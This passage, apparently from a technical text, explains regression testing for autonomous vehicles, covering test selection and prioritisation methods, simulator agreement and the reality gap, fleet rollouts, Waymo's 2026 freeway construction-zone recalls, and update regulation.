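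Some networks produce several outputs from shared early layers, such as a list of pedestrians and the state of the traffic lights. Engineers can freeze the shared layers and retrain only the final layers for pedestrians, so the traffic-light output for any given camera image stays exactly the same. But freezing limits how much the pedestrian detector can improve, because it can use only the features the shared layers already extract. The traffic-light output can still change on the road, because a car that brakes earlier for a pedestrian sees the next traffic light from a different place.

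## Choosing which tests to rerun after a change

A team that can't tell how far an edit's effects will spread could rerun every test that executes the edited code. This is Rothermel and Harrold's safe method. It let the tester of the function `avg` skip one test out of three, but it rarely lets the tester of a driving system skip any.

### Why almost every test executes the changed code

Suppose a team records which parts of its driving software run in three simulated scenarios.

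| Part of the software | Empty road | Parked van | Pedestrian at a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main code of localization, perception, prediction, planning and control | yes | yes | yes |
| Planner's code for overtaking | no | yes | no |
| Planner's code for stopping at a crossing | no | no | yes |

Even on an empty road, a car has to estimate its position, look for obstacles, plan a path and steer. If an engineer changes how the perception module filters lidar points, the safe method therefore selects all three tests, and would select all 5,000 if the team had that many. The same happens when engineers retrain a network, because every scenario uses it.

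*DriveFuzz* (2022) reports an experiment in which code coverage quickly stopped distinguishing between scenarios. A tool generated driving scenarios for Autoware for six hours while another program recorded which code ran. Coverage levelled off at about 32 per cent. The rest included code that driving doesn't use, such as displays and alternative controllers. Once coverage levelled off, the scenarios executed almost no new code, but the car kept driving in new ways, and it had collisions and broke speed limits. *DriveFuzz* explains that the behaviour of such a system depends mostly on the data its nodes exchange, not on which lines run.

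Recording which branches each scenario runs separates scenarios better than recording which functions it runs. The scenarios in *SafePlanner* (2026) executed 83.63 per cent of the functions in the part of Apollo's planner under test, but covered only 63.22 per cent of its decisions, the points where the code can take different paths. With branch records, testers can therefore skip scenarios with nothing to overtake after an edit to the overtaking code.

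Even then, the selection is not strictly safe, because the proof of safety assumes that a test takes the same path every time. In the earlier example of the parked van, a message that arrived ten milliseconds late made the car overtake instead of wait. If the team recorded a run in which the car waited, the tool would list the scenario as not using the overtaking code and skip it when that code changed.

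### What it costs to run everything

Selecting too many tests matters little when each takes a few milliseconds, but a simulated driving scenario can easily take several minutes, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022). In the DriveFuzz experiments, a run took 150 seconds on average, and the simulation itself took up 94 per cent of that time.

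At 150 seconds each, 1,000 scenarios take about 42 hours on one computer. Running each scenario ten times with the old version and ten times with the new one takes about 830 hours. Fifty computers could finish in 17 hours, which is fast enough for a release. But if the team merges 20 changes a day, testing one day's changes would take those computers two weeks.

### Selecting from a model of the robot and its surroundings

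A tool can choose tests using a description of the robot instead of its code. *Model-based Regression Testing of Autonomous Robots* (Honfi, Molnar and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method of this kind, developed in projects on household robots, automated forklifts and search-and-rescue robots. Engineers describe the robot's configuration and surroundings in formal models, and the tool selects tests based on what has changed in the models.

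For the restaurant robot, such a model might list a lidar, a camera and a tray as equipment, and tables, people and a kitchen door as surroundings. Each test is linked to the elements it involves. The tool compares the old model with the new one, marks the changed elements and those that depend on them, and selects every test linked to a marked element. If the restaurant replaces its kitchen door, the tool selects the deliveries that pass through the door and leaves out those that stay among the tables. A method based on code coverage would find no change, because the robot's code is the same.

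The selection depends on the quality of the links. If nobody recorded that the robot's radius determines which doors it can use, a change to the radius won't select the kitchen tests. If the robot gets a new pedestrian detector, the tool selects nearly every test, because nearly all of them involve people. Honfi and colleagues tested how their prototype scaled on models from a case study, but scaling well does not show how many faults the selected tests would miss.

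### Choosing varied scenarios

If all tests execute the same code, a team can at least avoid running many similar scenarios in a row. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) orders lane-keeping tests by how much their roads differ. It describes each road by 16 features, such as length, number of left turns and bend radius, rescaled so that no feature dominates. The difference between two tests is the Euclidean distance between their lists of features.

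One greedy algorithm orders tests by repeatedly adding the one with the highest score, which is its average distance from those already chosen divided by its running time. Suppose only test A has been chosen so far. Test B is at a distance of 0.2 from A and takes two minutes, C is at 3.0 and takes four, and D is at 1.5 and takes one. Their scores are 0.1, 0.75 and 1.5, so D comes next. B will probably run last, because it is so similar to A.

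Birchler and colleagues also used genetic algorithms to evolve test orders over thousands of generations. One version gives each order a single score that rewards placing varied, quick tests near the start. The other treats variety and running time as separate goals and picks an order that balances them. This table shows how many failing tests each method had found after a fifth of the total running time, for two of their three test suites.

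| Ordering method | 1,178 tests, 16 hours, 312 failing | 5,630 tests, 106 hours, 1,045 failing |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, two goals | 234 | 845 |
| Greedy algorithm | 203 | 760 |
| Genetic algorithm, one score | 176 | 719 |
| Random order | 87 | 225 |

Working out the order took the genetic algorithms less than 13 minutes on average, which is negligible compared with the running time.

Scenarios also vary in ways that road shape doesn't capture, such as traffic. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with industry practitioners, discusses a broader method that sorts recorded driving by skill, such as changing lanes, and generates plausible variations of each. The practitioners considered the method highly relevant but found it hard to say how much coverage to aim for, because a scenario has so many parameters.

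### Predicting which tests will fail

A learned predictor estimates from a scenario's features whether the car will fail it. In 2022, Birchler and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to make this prediction from road features. They tested it on a pool in which only about 5 per cent of tests failed, which is closer to a normal regression suite than a balanced pool is. Over 30 rounds, it selected 40 of the 50 failing tests and missed the other 10. It also skipped 549 of the 809 passing tests, which saved over 200 minutes.

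However, these failing tests were not regressions, because the study covered two driving agents (programs that drive the simulated car) and neither had an earlier version. A regression tester usually knows which tests the old version failed and wants to find tests that the old version passed but the new one fails. Predictors trained on the old version's results will probably favour tests that the old version already failed.

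A predictor trained on one driving agent may also be wrong about another. When Birchler and colleagues trained their classifiers on one agent and tested them on the other, average accuracy fell from 67.9 to 41 per cent, worse than a coin toss. In the opposite direction it fell only slightly, from an already poor 49.1 per cent to 47.8. Two versions of the same software usually resemble each other more than two unrelated agents do, so an ordinary update would probably reduce accuracy less, though retraining the planner might reduce it nearly as much.

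Later predictors are better at picking failing tests. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) used a neural network that processes the road as a sequence of segments, so it can account for a sharp bend after a long straight. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on 32,580 tests in 36 suites. On average, 80 per cent of the tests chosen by the best tool failed, compared with 38 per cent of those chosen at random.

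The competition did not score the tools on how many failing tests they left out, which matters more to a regression tester than the measures it used. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the best tool selected about 55 of about 69 failing tests per suite and missed about a fifth. Birchler and colleagues describe test selection as an open problem.

In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) predicted test results best when they combined road features with measurements of how the car drove, such as speed and steering. Those measurements exist only once the car has driven the scenario, so after an update a tester has them for the old version but not the new one. The prediction therefore relies on the two versions driving alike.

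### CRISP: reusing the margins from before the update

The old version's results also include robustness margins, which measure how close each run came to breaking a requirement. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) use these margins to order tests and to skip some of them. Unlike the lane-keeping studies above, theirs compares software before and after updates. Their tool, CRISP, is for updates that manufacturers send to vehicles wirelessly.

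They tested two driver-assistance functions in simulation. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the car at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping had to keep it within one metre of the lane's centre. They combined these functions with seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, and 22 scenarios, 12 of which copied real roads. After leaving out unsuitable combinations, they had 224 tests, 133 for cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. They put the running time at about 59 hours. Every test passed before the updates.

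CRISP runs the tests in order of their old margins, smallest first. Bombarda and colleagues made five updates and compared CRISP with random order and with AP-DISC, an existing method that starts with the tests whose output signals jump most abruptly. The last three columns show how many tests each method ran up to and including the first failure.

| Update | Tests that failed | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random |
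|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2. Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3. Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 4. Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 5. Lane keeping receives a tenth of the road's true curvature | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 |

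AP-DISC reached the first failure sooner on average, but CRISP scored higher on a measure of how early all the failing tests appear (0.74 against 0.69, where a random order scores about 0.5). Since all the failures after an update may have the same cause, developers who stop to fix the first one will probably care more about how soon it appears.

These updates also broke far more tests than most real ones would. When 46 of 133 tests fail, even a random order takes fewer than three tests on average to find a failure. If only one test in a suite of 1,000 fails, a random order takes about 500 on average, so a good ranking would save much more time. The experiment does not show whether CRISP would rank that test near the top.

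The second update deliberately shortens the following distance to 10 metres, while the tests still require 20. If a team wanted this change, some of the 23 failures would come from obsolete tests.

### What CRISP saves by skipping tests

CRISP can also test one vehicle in a scenario instead of all seven. If the largest and smallest of the seven old margins differ by no more than a threshold the team chooses, CRISP runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin. Otherwise it runs all seven. On the copy of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by at most 0.94. With a threshold of 5, CRISP tests only the pickup truck there, on the assumption that the other six vehicles would get the same result.

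The table shows the results with the highest threshold, which saves the most time. The numbers of failing tests follow from the published percentages.

| Update | Failing tests found | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 46 (85%) | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| 2 | 22 of 23 (96%) | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| 3 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| 4 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| 5 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

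Bombarda and colleagues summarise CRISP's results as a saving of up to about 4 hours with 95.6 per cent accuracy for some updates, and about 3.3 hours with 78.8 per cent accuracy on average. The 95.6 per cent figure comes from the second update alone, and the average does not show that CRISP missed 17 of 25 failures after the fourth.

An update to cruise control requires only the cruise-control tests, which take about 15 hours, and CRISP saves 27 per cent of that time. For lane keeping, it saves 30 per cent of 9.5 hours. Both percentages are of the time for that feature's tests, not of the 59 hours.

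The published times are hard to reconcile. The two groups of tests make up the whole suite, but their times of 15 and 9.5 hours add up to about 24.5 hours, not 59. With the highest threshold, CRISP should run one vehicle in each scenario, or 19 of the 133 cruise-control tests. Bombarda and colleagues say all tests take about the same time, so this should save about 86 per cent. The true saving may therefore be quite different from the reported one.

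If the pickup truck fails, CRISP also counts the failures of the other six vehicles as found, even though it never tested them. After the first update it ran at most 19 tests, so at least 20 of the 39 failures it counted as found were inferred. This does little harm if the developers fix the fault and then test all seven vehicles.

With a threshold of 5, CRISP saved time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failures. For lane keeping, Bombarda and colleagues concluded that no threshold achieved this. They could check for missed failures only because they had also run every test, which a team using CRISP to save time would not do.

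### When old margins predict new failures

Bombarda and colleagues give two conditions for CRISP to work well. An update must preserve the relationship between how close a test came to failing before the update and how the system behaves after it, and different vehicles must behave similarly in the same scenario.

The first condition is needed because a test's new margin is its old margin minus some loss, and the old margin doesn't show how large that loss will be for a particular update. Suppose three tests have margins of 2, 6 and 30 metres. If an update reduces every margin by 4 metres, only the first test fails, and CRISP runs it first. But if the update reduces the third margin by 35 metres and leaves the others unchanged, the only failing test runs last.

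A change that affects behavior far from the edited code can easily break this condition. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, a car waiting at a safe distance from a stopped school bus would probably have had a comfortable margin. The release's new prediction method made some of these cars drive on. Ranking tests by their old margins would have put such a scenario near the bottom, so a team short of time might never have run it.

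The second condition failed in the fourth update. In all 17 cases that CRISP missed, the representative vehicle passed and the untested one failed. An autopilot that handles the hardest case may still fail an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues more generally that worst-case analysis and coverage are not guaranteed to work unless engineers design autopilots to be testable.

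### Running tests later or not at all

If a team ranks its tests and eventually runs them all, a bad ranking only delays the discovery of failures. This makes ranking attractive even when the prediction behind it is weak.

Skipping tests is riskier because a test that nobody ran provides no evidence about the new version. Rerunning a scenario that has a 30-metre margin and has passed after each of the last 50 updates is usually not worth two and a half minutes of computing. But those passes are evidence about 50 other changes, and regression testing is meant to catch a change whose effects differ from theirs.

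The team also can't infer much about the skipped tests from the ones it ran, because it chose those for being unusual. Running a random sample of the skipped tests helps. If all 300 tests in a sample pass, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the skipped tests would have failed. With 5,000 skipped tests, that could still mean nearly 50 failures.

The team can also rotate the skipped tests, for example by running a different fifth of them every night, so that each test runs at least once every five days. If a test fails, the cause could be any of about 100 changes, assuming 20 a day. Developers can find it by testing the version halfway through those changes and repeating this with the half that contains the fault. This takes about seven steps, and each step needs many runs if the test is flaky.

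### Quick checks on every change, everything before a release

Selecting tests by code coverage still works well for small components. A test that calls one function, as the tests of `avg` do, executes little other code, so most edits don't affect most of these tests. A team can therefore select tests this way after each change and run the slow simulations later.

| When | What the team runs | What a pass supports |
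|---|---|---|
| On every change, within minutes | Component tests selected by coverage, replay of recorded drives through the changed module, a few short simulations | The component still gives acceptable results on these inputs, and the car can still drive |
| Every night | Scenarios that must never fail, the highest-ranked of the others, and a random sample of the rest | There is no large loss in the scenarios that ran, and probably few failures among those that did not |
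| Before a release | The full suite, with repeated runs of the old and new versions, and tests on real vehicles | No scenario in the suite has got worse by more than the number of runs can detect |

A team could reasonably merge a change after the quick checks, but it should not release the change on those checks alone. The nightly run depends on the ranking, so the team should compare the ranking with the full suite's results before each release. If tests ranked near the bottom keep failing in the full suite, the old margins are not predicting the new failures, and the nightly run needs more random tests and fewer chosen by rank.

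Urgent fixes are the hardest case, because the full suite may take days while vehicles with the fault are already on the road. Restoring an earlier version, as Tesla did on some cars after its faulty 2021 release, gives a team time to run the full suite on the fix. The earlier version must not have the fault, and it must still work with everything else that has changed since.

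## What a passed test suite does not show

Even a full suite run many times covers only the scenarios in it, and usually only in a simulator. When every scenario passes, a team needs separate evidence for each conclusion it may draw: that the robot still handles those scenarios, that it would also handle them outside the simulator, and that the update is safe to release.

Suppose a new version of a delivery robot passes 200 simulated runs in which a pedestrian steps out at 1.4 metres per second. If the pass/fail check is sound, this is good evidence that the robot still handles that scenario in simulation. To conclude that it would stop on a real pavement, the team has to check the simulator against real robots. To conclude that the update is safe, the team also needs to know how the robot copes with situations missing from the suite, such as a child on a scooter, and how often those situations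 occur.

Even the tested scenarios may go differently if the robot's software differs from what the team tested. Engineers often compress a neural network to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). Like the new detector in the earlier example, a compressed network might report some pedestrians with a confidence just below the planner's threshold. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous driving, described repeating the simulated tests after compression.

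### One road in three simulators

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested a lane-keeping system trained on images from three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. It never failed on 16 roads, which it drove ten times in each simulator. On another road, 70 metres long with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

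Repeating the runs would not show which simulator is right. Repetition averages out random variation, but not the differences between the simulators' physics and graphics. BeamNG, for example, models a car body that deforms, while the other two treat the car as rigid.

Sorokin and colleagues' tool, MultiSim, looks for roads on which the car fails in more than one simulator. It runs every candidate road in two simulators and gives it four scores: how far the car strayed from the lane's centre in each simulator, how much those two distances differ, and how different the road is from those already tried. A genetic algorithm then creates new roads from those that score best. The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres, and MultiSim reports a road only if the car fails in both simulators. It would not report a road on which the car strays 2.9 metres in one simulator and 0.6 in the other.

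For three lane-keeping systems, the researchers ran a sample of the reported failures five times each in the third simulator. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it recurred every time.

| Search method | Reported failures that the other simulators confirmed |
|---|---|
| MultiSim, two simulators throughout | 70% |
| Separate searches in two simulators, with the roads exchanged afterwards | 65% |
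| One simulator | 47% |

The comparison slightly favours MultiSim, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur five times in each of two other simulators, while one from MultiSim had to recur five times in only one other. The share also depended heavily on the choice of simulators, which the average does not show. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99 per cent for one driving system and 98 per cent for another, but 25 per cent for the third. The best pair for that third system was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80 per cent.

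MultiSim is useful for discarding false alarms, but a team that wants to release an update has to worry more about false passes. If the car leaves its lane in BeamNG but not in Udacity, MultiSim sets the road aside, although the failure may be real. It would be safer to treat the result as unresolved and test the road with a real car. Agreement between simulators isn't proof either, because they can share mistakes. Udacity and Donkey, for instance, both use the Unity game engine.

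### Passes in a cheap simulator

Many teams run most of their tests in a fast, simple simulator and keep a detailed one for the important cases. In *SimFusion* (November 2026), Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues measured how well the two kinds agree. Their simple simulators gave the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and used simplified vehicle physics. Their detailed ones, CARLA and BeamNG, modelled the physics more fully and took between 1.8 and 4 times as long per test. In CARLA, the software also had to detect obstacles from simulated lidar data.

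Across 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator produced the same pass or fail result in 78.5 per cent of cases for Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and in 62.3 per cent for the motion planner FrenetiX. Most of the matching results were passes, and only 1.7 per cent of the scenarios failed in both.

The researchers report that the simple simulators missed real failures more often than they produced false ones. The precision and recall figures in the same paper imply the opposite, and that the two agreement rates are swapped, so it is unclear from these numbers which error is more common.

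The same study later gives clearer evidence about false passes. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed, whether the two simulators will agree. It uses the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8 and the detailed one otherwise. This took 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations than searching in the detailed simulator alone, and found 2.1 times as many failures on average. The researchers then used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple one. In an emergency-braking test with Autoware Mini, 20 per cent of them failed, and with FrenetiX, 16 per cent did.

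The classifier had predicted that the simulators would agree on these scenarios. But the search targets dangerous situations, so an ordinary regression suite probably has a smaller share of false passes. A team can estimate its own share by rerunning a random sample of its passed tests in the detailed simulator.

### A simulated car and a real one

A detailed simulator can be wrong too, and only a physical test can show this. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a simulated copy of a small car and the indoor tracks it drove on. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a modular driving system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor.

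They also tried two methods in between. In one, the real car drove on the real track but its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the researchers added virtual objects to the real sensor data before the software received it. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Software and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car |
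|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Some software that worked in reality failed in simulation, and some that failed in reality passed in simulation. On an easier track, every run succeeded in all four set-ups, so a team that compared the simulator with reality only on that track would have found no problem.

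For the modular system, the researchers traced the difference to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did. With so few runs, a result as uneven as 0 failures in 8 against 4 in 8 would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A toy-sized car indoors may also differ from its simulation in different ways than a full-sized car on a road does.

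Regression testing requires less accuracy from a simulator than this comparison does, because the simulator only has to predict which of two versions drives worse, not whether the car will crash. If it makes every car brake a little too well, both versions benefit, and the difference between them may still be about right. This fails when the update changes how the software uses something that the simulator gets wrong. For example, a retrained camera model might start to mistake reflections on wet tarmac for lane markings, and a simulator that draws wet roads without reflections would not reveal it.

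*In the Driver's Seat* reports that practitioners judged a simulator's realism by what they needed it for, and said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were hard to reproduce. A team should therefore want more real-world evidence for a retrained perception model than for a new planner.

None of these experiments compared an old and a new version of the same software, so they don't show how often simulation results favor the worse version. A team could measure this by driving both versions on a test track through a sample of the suite's scenarios, including some that neither version failed in simulation. The team should also investigate regressions that appear only in simulation, because *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that false alarms lead engineers to spend time on faults in the simulator instead of faults in the car.

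### Shadow running

Driving on real roads exposes an update to situations that nobody thought to put in the suite. Two practitioners interviewed by Afzal and colleagues described field tests lasting one or two weeks after each development cycle. A field test with only a few robots can't cover much ground in two weeks, so companies with large fleets can also use the fleet itself for testing.

In shadow running, the new version runs on the vehicle and computes what it would do, while the old version or a human drives. Engineers then look at the moments when the new version would have acted differently. This is open-loop replay with live data, so it also can't show what would have happened next if the new version had been driving, but it does show how the new version responds to current conditions, such as roadworks set up that morning. It also shows whether the software runs on the vehicle's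 own computer, although running two versions at once loads the processor more than running one, so the test itself may cause some of the delays.

Shadow running can catch a bad decision at the moment it begins. A new version that planned to drive on past a stopped school bus would have differed from an old version that was still waiting, but somebody would still have had to notice the difference. If two versions differ noticeably once every 100 miles, a fleet that covers two million miles a week produces 20,000 differences, and a fault as rare as the school bus one would account for one or two of them. The team can't review them all, but it could review every difference near a school bus, a police officer or a row of cones.

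### How much driving a rare fault needs

In a staged rollout, a company gives the update to a small share of its vehicles and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a shadow version, the new version controls the vehicle, so this is a closed-loop test with real road users. A bad update also harms fewer people this way than if the whole fleet received it at once.

A small share of the fleet reveals only common faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, the vehicles must drive about three times the average distance between its occurrences, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound. This table applies that rule to a fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly what NHTSA reported for Waymo in 2025.

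| The fault occurs once in | 1% of the fleet | 10% of the fleet | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 1.5 weeks | 1 day | 2.5 hours |
| 1 million miles | 3 years | 15 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 290 years | 29 years | 3 years |

American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. A rollout of a few weeks can therefore show whether an update makes cars brake for no reason every day, but not whether it changes the rate of fatal crashes.

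These are the times needed to see a fault once, which is enough only if the old version never had it. If an event already happens once in a million miles and the update doubles the rate, the sample-size formula for comparing two versions shows that detecting the change takes about 24 million miles on each. With half the fleet on each version, that takes 24 weeks, and most companies will have released several more updates by then. Companies can use more frequent events, such as hard braking or small safety margins, as early signs, provided these rise and fall with crashes.

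As in physical trials, both versions have to be tested under comparable conditions. A company should therefore choose at random which vehicles in each city get the new version, instead of comparing the new version in sunny Phoenix with the old one in foggy San Francisco.

### What monitoring can notice

Field monitoring continues after the whole fleet has the update, and by then there is enough driving to find fairly rare faults. But a person or a system must still recognise each failure, which is the oracle problem again. This is especially difficult for perception faults, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone will not record that it has driven into one.

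The company then depends on other sources, such as passengers, road workers and the police. Road agencies plan many closures in advance, so a program could also independently check each car's recorded route against the list of closed lanes the next day. This wouldn't catch a car that entered a lane the police had closed ten minutes earlier.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 shows how a fault can persist through several attempts to deal with it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, contains the company's account of the spring. The autumn dates come from two press accounts of the next recall report, Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

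| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it detects and responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again while it looks for the causes |
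| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on the vehicles. Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents with closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
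| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

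California's Department of Motor Vehicles warned of an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and an incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department dates one entry, by three cars on Route 101, to 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), so that entry may be one of the eight autumn incidents.

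The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt in the state in a year. For now, the new recall's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

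Waymo did not call the spring fault a regression. It named no release that introduced the fault, and it left the cause field in its report blank. Press accounts of the November report mention no such release either. The cars may never have handled some closures well. The return of the incidents also does not show that a later update undid the June fix. That fix may not have covered the kinds of closure the cars met in October, and some of the autumn incidents involved Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

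The case does show how hard it is to verify a fix. The accounts list no incidents between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October. Even if there really were none, 14 weeks without an incident is weak evidence that the new software worked unless we know how many closed lanes the cars met in that time.

Counting cars can also overstate the evidence. The seven cars on 18 May may all have met the same closure, in which case they are closer to one failure than seven. Likewise, 300 cars that correctly pass one row of cones are closer to one success than 300. To claim that a car fails at fewer than 1 per cent of closures, Waymo would need about 300 different closures without a failure, with varied signs, cone spacing, lighting and traffic.

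A team should replay the recorded incidents on the repaired software, but passing them shows only that the car now copes with those closures. The fix is most likely to work on these closures because engineers have studied them closely. A better test would use closures the engineers did not see while writing the fix. The fix can also cause regressions. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone may brake on an open freeway because a cone has fallen off a lorry.

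### What the rules require of an update

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need NHTSA's approval before they release an update. Their main duty starts when they decide that a vehicle has a safety defect. They then have five working days to report it to NHTSA and must give the owner a free remedy.

A recall report must describe the remedy. In the first version of its June report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in a single sentence. It added a detailed description in July. In an earlier recall, Waymo had temporarily restricted where its cars drove in certain weather, and NHTSA told the company to amend its report because it had not yet described the final remedy. The form has a field for how the repaired component differs from the recalled one, but none for test results on either the fault or the behaviour that should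 have stayed the same. NHTSA can ask for such evidence afterwards, as it did when it queried Waymo's school bus fix.

California has more direct control because driverless services need a permit that the state can restrict. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the freeway restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it, comes closer to requiring regression testing. It came into force in 2021 and requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record which vehicle systems the update may affect and whether it alters anything the authorities approved, and must confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. If the update affects an approved characteristic, the manufacturer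 needs the authority's agreement before releasing it. Vehicles that receive updates wirelessly must be able to return to the earlier version or reach a safe state if the installation fails.

The regulation therefore requires a form of change impact analysis and some testing. It does not specify how many scenarios the manufacturer must rerun or how often, nor does it require a comparison with the old version. A manufacturer could also list the affected systems as required and still miss an effect like the one on the school buses, since prediction and planning would both have been on the list.

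The European Union added rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. They include an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety and a duty to report safety-relevant events once the vehicles are in use. They set no numerical limit on how much worse an update may make the driving in any one situation. A regulator who wanted evidence about a fix like Waymo's could ask how many different closed lanes the cars encountered, and how many they entered, with the old software and with the new. Neither the American form nor the UN regulation requires these numbers.
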